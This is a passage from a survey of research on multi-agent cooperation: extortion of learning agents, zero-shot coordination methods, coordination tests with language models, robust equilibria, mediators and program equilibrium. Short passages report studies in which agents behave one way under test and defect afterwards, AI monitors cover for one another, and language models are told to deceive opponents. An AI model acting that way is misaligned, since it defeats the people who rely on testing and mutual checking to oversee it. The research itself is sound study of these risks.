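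An agent that infers its counterpart's strategy and plays a best response can be extorted. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the tit-for-tat example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability 0.6 after the agent cooperates and never after the agent defects. Over a long game, the agent averages about 1 by always defecting, 1.7 by alternating and 1.8 by always cooperating. Its best response is to always cooperate, which gives the counterpart an average of 3.8.

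*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this weakness can lead to cooperation. The researchers trained small sequence models by reinforcement learning on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated opponents that followed simple fixed rules, and it had to work out from the moves which kind it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

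When the researchers told the learners at the start which opponent they faced, or left out the fixed opponents, the learners ended up defecting. To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps. First, they trained a model against only the fixed opponents, and it learned to identify each one and play a best response within a single game. They then froze this model and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting models against each other, and each pushed the other into cooperating more.

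The experiments cover one game and small networks, and the cooperating models had all trained in the same kind of population. The last step also depended on both models continuing to learn. The frozen model could adapt within a game but could not change how it adapted, so it kept giving its counterpart the larger share. A deployed language model with fixed parameters could be in the same position if another developer trained an agent against it.

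## Cooperating with partners an agent has never met

Two agents that want the same thing have no reason to extort or deceive each other, but an agent that follows an equilibrium strategy can still do badly with a partner it has never met. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, nine of which are identical. Both players score 1 point if they pull the same one of the nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

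Both players pulling the same lever is always an equilibrium. Nine of these equilibria share the highest payoff, 1, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer any one of them. Two players who pick independently among the nine levers match one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Playing safe doesn't help, because the safety-level strategy spreads its probability over all ten levers and guarantees only about 0.1.

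Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay each player 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine by accident. It scores 1 with copies of itself, but agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine. Choosing the 0.9 lever would always work, because both players can recognise it as the only one with its payoff. Payoff dominance rules out this lever because the other nine equilibria pay both players more.

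### How Other-Play finds the distinctive lever

Other-Play is a version of self-play that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the nine identical levers can swap labels freely, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever would change the payoffs. During training, Other-Play pairs the agent with a copy of itself whose labels it has shuffled in one of these ways. The agent looks for the strategies that maximise

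average over φ of U(s₁, φ(s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two players' strategies, U is their shared expected payoff and φ is a randomly chosen symmetry.

If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability x, the shuffling spreads the rest of the partner's probability evenly over the other nine levers, so the average score is 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9. This is 0.11 at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at x = 1. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with partners they had never met.

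Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided that the labels mean nothing to either agent. This makes Other-Play an equilibrium between developers choosing training methods. As with any equilibrium, the guarantee holds only if the other side plays its part. An Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game scores nothing, because the Other-Play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and the self-play agent never does.

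Two developers who both choose Other-Play may still end up with incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two players each choose one of two levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. They can only guess in the first round. If their choices match, they could both repeat their choice or both switch in the second round, and Other-Play may produce either plan. An agent that learned to repeat will then always fail with one that learned to switch.

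### Ad hoc teamwork, zero-shot coordination and cross-play

An older name for the problem of unfamiliar partners is ad hoc teamwork. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) defines it as collaboration without prior coordination. One developer controls a single agent, and other people program its teammates, which may not be designed to work with strangers. The agent typically learns about its teammates as it plays, for instance by updating its beliefs about their types.

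Hu and colleagues pose the problem of zero-shot coordination, which makes stronger assumptions about the partner. The developers may agree on a general training method but not on a strategy for a particular game, and each can assume that the others have also prepared their agents to work with unfamiliar partners. The agents do not practice together, and in the original version of the problem they cannot adjust their strategies once they meet.

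Researchers can test agents for either problem with cross-play. They train several agents separately, pair them with each other and average the scores. If the average is far below what the agents score with copies of themselves, they probably depend on conventions that their partners don't share.

Hu and colleagues used cross-play to test Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so they benefit from conventions about what a hint means. Twelve agents trained by a strong self-play method averaged 24.0 when paired with themselves and 2.5 when paired with each other. Adding Other-Play, with the card colours as the symmetry, raised the cross-play average to 15.3. When the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play, the average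 reached 22.1.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Their average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent's good cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. It had averaged 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training.

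Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the symmetries it is given. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours could not disrupt that convention, but a stranger would be unlikely to guess it.

### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues had already tested self-play agents with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. Unlike an opponent's mistake in a two-player zero-sum game, a partner's mistake in Overcooked hurts both players, especially if the agent's plan relies on perfect play.

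The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to play well with this simulated person, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the simulated person scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Its overall advantage over each of the others was statistically significant.

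The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that the simulated person behaved erratically and so exposed its partner to more situations, but they thought it unlikely. But in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents failed with new partners in Overcooked largely because they met unfamiliar situations. Training the agents on situations that an unknown partner might cause removed much of the problem. They concluded that the original game was unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and designed new kitchens where experience of every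 situation is not enough. The 2019 study still shows that self-play agents made poor partners for people, but it is weaker evidence that clashing conventions were the main cause.

### Incompatible conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy provides better evidence of clashing conventions. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They often need each other's support to attack, and a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train DORA, the program that MacQueen and Wright cite, to play the version without messages. They trained another DORA agent on a two-player variant, which is zero-sum. That agent averaged 78 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck.

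In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. A program as good as the others should get about 14.3 per cent of the points. SearchBot is an earlier program based on records of human games, and the "human-started" program began with human games before training by self-play.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
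| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5 |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2 |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3 |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2 |

DORA did badly even when it played with agents from a second run of its own training method. The same approach had beaten experts in the two-player game, so general weakness probably doesn't explain the result. The results suggest that each run reached a different equilibrium, in which agents trained outside that run do badly.

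Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept a program called Diplodocus closer to human conventions. During training, each simulated player maximised

Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − λD(sᵢ, τᵢ),

where τᵢ is a strategy learned by imitating people and D measures how far the player's own strategy departs from it. A player with a high λ mostly imitates people, and one with a λ near zero mostly pursues points. If two orders are equally good, any penalty at all makes the player favour the one that people use more often. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of λ values but used a low one itself, so it could expect human-like play from others while playing more strongly.

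In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, and DORA averaged 13. A simpler program, trained to give a best response to imitated human play, averaged 23 per cent. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the results are too imprecise to establish that Diplodocus was better than the simpler program. But both used human data, and both did much better than DORA.

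### Training with many partners or in many kitchens

Records of human play are often unavailable, so other researchers train an agent with a variety of partners. But these partners may all play only for points, which would not prepare the agent for a person with other preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who prefers tomatoes tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with many partners keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless.

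*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have different conventions from each other. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to beat the score people reached with an expert human partner. The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned just one would have suited only some of them.

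Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent for all kinds of kitchens, which might force it to learn more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) took this approach, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Varying the kitchens led to better cross-play scores than varying the partners, and the resulting agent cooperated better with people than one trained in a population. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and environments.

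### Language models as teammates

In the lever game, the labels mean nothing to the players. Language models have learned from human writing, so they may find some labels more natural than others, just as two tourists trying to meet in New York might both think of the Empire State Building. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* and found that, without communicating, the models often coordinated at least as well as people. But the models consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on cultural nuance.

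In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew they were playing with copies of themselves did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most kinds of two-player game. In larger teams, most models did worse than the benchmark once they had three actions to choose from.

Labels can also give agents false confidence. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. If Bob is a stranger, the two have not agreed what the light means, so the best plan is to remove the wall for a certain net gain of 5 points.

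Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model called its own reading natural or usual, though Gemini had first acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from 75, when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, but the copies still did not agree on a signal.

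The researchers also had models choose between a lever that paid 1.01 and one with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Both levers are distinctive, so the agents need to agree on which kind of distinctiveness matters.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared set of instructions, such as a warning against conventions that could just as well be reversed. This reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the warning made the agents too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention during play. As with Other-Play, the developers must agree on the instructions beforehand.

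Newer models have done much better at writing programs that cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 up to two hours to write and revise a program for a cooperative game. They asked for a program that would work with independently written partners, but the models could test it only with copies of itself. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

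These programs had the highest cross-play scores in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged −55 with each other, Other-Play agents 4, and the best earlier method 46. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 137, almost the same as the 138 they scored with themselves. Programs written by different models also worked well together, including in two new kitchens that the models could not have seen.

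Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by older models coordinated poorly, but those models wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to more capable models, but also found that repeated testing and revision was essential for consistently high scores. Greater capability doesn't always help. When the models chose moves directly in the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The models may also coordinate well partly because they learned from similar text, which would help less with a partner from a different background.

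### The Concordia contest

Strangers often have partly conflicting interests, so an agent must also judge whether to cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this judgement in language-model agents in simulated social situations. In the five settings, agents agreed on a pub, haggled, negotiated the formation of a state, organised collective action by workers or took part in a reality show. Entrants designed the memory, prompts and other code around a language model, but did not supply the model.

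The organisers tested the agents in new scenarios with unfamiliar characters, some naively generous, some stubborn and some willing to cooperate only if others did. In "resident" tests, copies of the entrant's agent formed the majority, which showed whether they could keep cooperating alongside a few outsiders who behaved differently. In "visitor" tests, the agent was in the minority and had to work out the group's customs. The five best agents then played with each other to decide the winner.

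Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. These results may understate what current models can do. The organisers also chose settings and characters that gave agents a chance to do well through mutual gains, which a real counterpart may not offer.

### Whether test partners are too few or too alike

Most cross-play tests pair agents that run the same training code with different random seeds, so a high score may show only that the method produces agents that suit each other. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether small differences in code would matter. They trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the code on the cooperative card game Yokai and kept the 11 that played well enough with themselves. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and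 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is reassuring for developers who agree on Other-Play, at least in Yokai, but the test didn't cover partners trained by another method.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents trained by different methods and found that many scored much lower than they did with partners trained by their own method. The paper also introduced a method that blocks certain situations during training to produce more varied partners. Agents trained this way did better, in that their scores dropped less.

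In Hanabi, the difference can be large. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides test partners trained on a large collection of human games. Chirra and colleagues used these partners and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions popular among human players. The table gives average scores, counting a game as zero if the players lose all their lives.

| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Partners trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
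|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, given the conventions | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Self-play with extra randomness, which discourages agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, scored highest when separate runs of the same method were paired, but lowest with partners trained on human games. Off-belief learning, which limits what agents may infer from each other's past moves, did well with those partners but badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. A designer who looked only at the first column would have rejected Claude's program, although it did by far the best of the first four agents with the bot.

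The last two agents did best with the bot because they knew its conventions. This advantage is realistic, since people often agree on conventions before a game of Hanabi, but an agent that meets a stranger would not have it.

Adding partners to a test does not necessarily make it more realistic. Chirra and colleagues point out that even a varied population may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. Partners trained on human games are still only stand-ins for people, and the Hanabi challenge calls for direct tests with people. In Carroll and colleagues' study, agents trained with a simulated person had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when paired with real people than when paired with another simulated person. They suspect this was because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do.

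## Equilibria that withstand deviation, mediators and programs that read each other

Agents coordinate with strangers far more reliably if their developers have agreed on something beforehand, such as a training method or a set of instructions. Researchers have proposed other things agents could share to make an equilibrium safer to follow. Some proposals use a stricter definition of equilibrium than Nash's. Others change the game by adding a trusted third party or letting the players' programs read each other.

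### Resilience and immunity

Nash equilibrium does not account for coalitions or for the harm a deviation does to everyone else. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) proposed stronger conditions in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. Let s be a strategy profile, and let Uᵢ(τ, s) be player i's expected payoff when a group deviates to the strategies τ and everyone else follows s.

- The profile is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members: Uᵢ(τ, s) ≤ Uᵢ(s) for every player i in the group.
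- The profile is t-immune if no group of up to t players can harm the rest by deviating: Uᵢ(τ, s) ≥ Uᵢ(s) for every player i outside the group.

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient by definition. Resilience also rules out deviations that benefit only one member of the group, because that member might have hijacked the others' computers or promised them a share of the gains.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of n agents at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because nobody can get more than 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single agent that crashes or leaves reduces the others' payoff to 0. If every other agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of crashing or leaving, an agent at a table of 69 still does slightly better by staying.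 At a table of 100, it expects only 2 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74 from staying and would get 1 by leaving.

Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, and it is t-immune for every t, since an agent that leaves always gets 1. Immunity therefore doesn't make an equilibrium good. In the stag hunt, no equilibrium is both 2-resilient and 1-immune. The stag equilibrium is 2-resilient but not 1-immune. The hare equilibrium is 1-immune, but both hunters would gain by switching to stag together, so it isn't 2-resilient.

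The t deviators may be working properly but have goals the designer did not expect. Halpern mentions the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users who shared files took on legal risk and got nothing obvious in return. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, yet the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) defines a (k, t)-robust equilibrium as a strategy profile that is t-immune and remains k-resilient for the other players whatever the t deviators do. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1 and t = 0. Halpern notes that many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium for other values of k and t.

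### Replacing a trusted third party with conversation

A trusted mediator can make robust equilibria possible. In the Byzantine agreement problem, an army's loyal soldiers must all attack or all retreat, and must follow their general's preference if the general is loyal. Up to t of the soldiers, perhaps including the general, are traitors. Without a mediator, a treacherous general could tell half the army to attack and the other half to retreat. A mediator prevents this by taking the general's preference once and passing the same order to everyone.

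In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) worked out when players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. The table shows what the players need for the equilibrium to withstand one self-interested deviator and one player who might do anything (k = t = 1).

| Number of players | What they need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Private channels | Exact |
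| 6 | Private channels, known payoffs and a punishment | Exact |
| 5 | Cryptography, or a way to broadcast to everyone | Approximate |
| 3 or 4 | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate |

A punishment here is a way for the remaining players to make everyone worse off than in the equilibrium. In the approximate cases, a player may still gain slightly by deviating. With fewer players or weaker tools, the mediator cannot be replaced in some games, though it may still be replaceable in others.

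A protocol from the 2006 paper shows why a designer may need to know the players' payoffs. Several players hold pieces of a secret and can reconstruct it only by pooling them. A player who collects the others' pieces but withholds its own would learn the secret alone. To deter this, the protocol gives out new pieces in every round. The pieces contain the real secret with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and players can't tell which until they pool them. If anyone withholds a piece, the others stop for good. Suppose a player values learning the secret with everyone else at 2, learning it alone at 3 and never learning it at 0. The player gets 3α on average by withholding and 2 by cooperating, so α must be at most 2/3. A designer who doesn't know these values can't tell whether α is low enough.

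The players also need to know how many of them there are. *Cheating by Duplication* (Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy, 2017) studies networks in which one agent can pose as several. In a fair leadership election among ten agents, posing as two raises an agent's chance of winning from 1/10 to 2/11. The paper shows that an equilibrium for this task is possible only if the agents already know the size of the network to within one. For some other tasks, knowing any finite upper limit is enough. Software is easy to copy, so agents that don't know each other may have no reliable count.

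*Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) considers agents that must agree on a value and give each agent's preference a fair chance of being chosen. If even one agent might crash, no protocol is an equilibrium in every possible circumstance. Suppose that agent's last message before crashing would tip the decision towards the value it prefers. A recipient who prefers the other value can pretend the message never arrived. The paper recovers a Nash equilibrium by assuming that the agents know how likely each pattern of crashes is, and that the probabilities meet certain conditions. An agent that lies then risks being caught, in which case the group reaches no agreement.

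Agents from different developers could often meet the technical requirements, since encrypted channels and public-key infrastructure are standard on the internet. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that this moves trust from the mediator to the infrastructure. It is harder to ensure that every developer uses the same protocol and that at most t agents misbehave. If many agents run on the same language model, a single flaw could make them all fail together.

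### Mediators that play for their clients

In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator only recommends actions. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, consider one that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the choice to it, under a contract it has published in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the lone cooperator 0. The mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. This adds a third option to the game:

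| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect | Player 2: delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Player 1: defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: delegate | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Delegating earns the same as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 4 instead of 1 if the other player delegates. It is therefore weakly dominant, and it guarantees the safety level of 1. A designer can recommend it without predicting what the other player will do.

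A mediator can help in the congestion game too, though delegating is not dominant there. If both agents delegate, the mediator tosses a coin to decide which one takes the fast line, and each averages 5. If only one delegates, the mediator plays the safety-level strategy for it, which takes the fast line with probability 2/5 and secures 3.6. The agent that refused to delegate then expects at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, less than the 5 it would have averaged by delegating.

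Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied a mediator that cannot fine players or forbid any action. They looked for arrangements in which delegating to it is best for every possible coalition, whatever the remaining players do. A mediator that sees only who has delegated can achieve this in essentially no game except the prisoner's dilemma. In most games, it must also see what the other players have chosen before it acts for its clients, as it could if it ran the router that carries all their moves. Even a fully informed mediator cannot achieve this in general in zero-sum games or when users compete for machines to run their jobs.

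Another kind of mediator promises payments. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz cite an earlier proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that such promises can turn any Nash equilibrium into one in dominant strategies, at no cost if everyone plays the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose a third party promises 8 to any hunter who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare. Stag then earns 9 if the partner hunts stag and 8 if the partner hunts hare, compared with 8 and 7 for hare, so stag is dominant. The third party pays nothing when both hunt stag, but has to pay the 8 if one hunter's program crashes.

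The designer of a mediator may not know in advance what it should do for the agents that delegate to it. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside learning agents in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When they trained it only to maximise the group's total reward, agents could refuse to delegate, either because the mediator did not serve their interests or because they could exploit those who had delegated. Adding constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent addressed this problem. The method does not protect against coalitions. Ivanov and colleagues left that to future work because the number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

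Agents from different developers could use such a mediator, perhaps an online marketplace or an exchange, without knowing anything about each other's code. But their developers would have to trust it to keep to its contract, and it would need to control its clients' moves. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern point out that companies can hire an auditing firm as a mediator, while groups that form briefly on the internet may not have time to find one they all trust.

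### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had players submit programs to a shared computer, which removed the need for a mediator's judgement. Each program can read the others' code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the two players' code is identical and defects otherwise.

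If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 4 with the payoffs above. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by deviating. The program also never cooperates with a defector, so it secures the safety level.

The same idea works in any game. Each program contains an agreed strategy for every player and a punishment for each player whose code differs. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any strategy profile that gives every player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Players in repeated games can also support many outcomes by threatening to punish later, while programs can punish within a single round. But so many outcomes qualify that the players again face the problem of choosing among equilibria, and they must solve it before they submit their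 programs.

The test for identical code is fragile. If two developers write the same program but one adds a space or names a variable differently, the programs defect against each other and each player gets 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A developer could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to know each one in advance.

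### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system called Peano arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if a proof of them existed:

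1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program will find it, and so each will cooperate.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever the system proves a statement of this form, it also proves the conclusion. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

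The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. FairBot's main flaw is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 6. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

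A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for. Cooperation survives if the limit is high enough, but the outcome also depends heavily on what the program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled an open question about two programs with the same limit. The first defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long one, so the two must take opposite actions. The first never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the second cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with the proof assistant Lean.

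### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the problem with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. The chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating further, which takes 1/ε steps on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

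Two such programs always cooperate, because the last one in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Its protection is slightly weaker than FairBot's, since with the payoffs above it averages 0.95 against an unconditional defector, just below the safety level of 1. Oesterheld also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

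Programs that use proof or simulation don't need identical code, but each still needs reliable access to the other. Developers of commercial models usually keep the weights secret, and nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network's behaviour from its weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* suggests that language models could act as approximate interpreters of each other's code, which is more practical but lacks the certainty of a proof.

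Duclaux and colleagues analysed programs that see only part of each other. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action. They proved that program equilibria in pure strategies then lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent beforehand doesn't help if the agent can tell the test from the real interaction, because it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a risk where developers rely on AI systems to check each other, since the systems might cover for one another.

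### Language models in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent with every other name in the code scrambled too. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of even a few per cent could be harmful if an agent commits to cooperate after a single reading.

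They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each program played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. The models could then read the opposing program and rewrite their own, for ten versions in all. Some models were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

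The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first version and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit-for-tat. This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The simulation included only these three types, all based on one model, so it can't show whether another developer's program could invade either population.

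### Learning rules in equilibrium

The proposals so far assume that the players know the game. In the early 2000s, Ronen Brafman and Tennenholtz dropped this assumption with learning equilibrium. Each player chooses a learning rule for a repeated game whose payoffs it may not know at first. The rules must form an equilibrium, so that no player gains in the long run by switching to another rule, whichever game in a given class they are playing. In an efficient learning equilibrium, this holds after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. If everyone follows the rules, their payoffs must also become as good as those in a Nash equilibrium of the actual game within a similar time.

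In the congestion game, two such rules could have the agents spend four rounds trying every combination of lines, so that both learn all the payoffs. The agents then take turns on the fast line and average 5 each. If one departs from the schedule, the other takes the fast line with probability 4/5 from then on. The deviator can then average no more than 3.6, so any early gain soon disappears.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an efficient learning equilibrium exists whenever the players can observe each other's actions and payoffs, but may not exist when they can't. Agents from different developers might see each other's actions, but they would rarely see each other's payoffs. They would also need compatible rules. If two agents both expect to start on the fast line in odd rounds, each will treat the other as a deviator and begin to punish it. Fudenberg and Levine's objection to the normative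 agenda applies here too, since the theory doesn't explain how independent developers would choose compatible rules.
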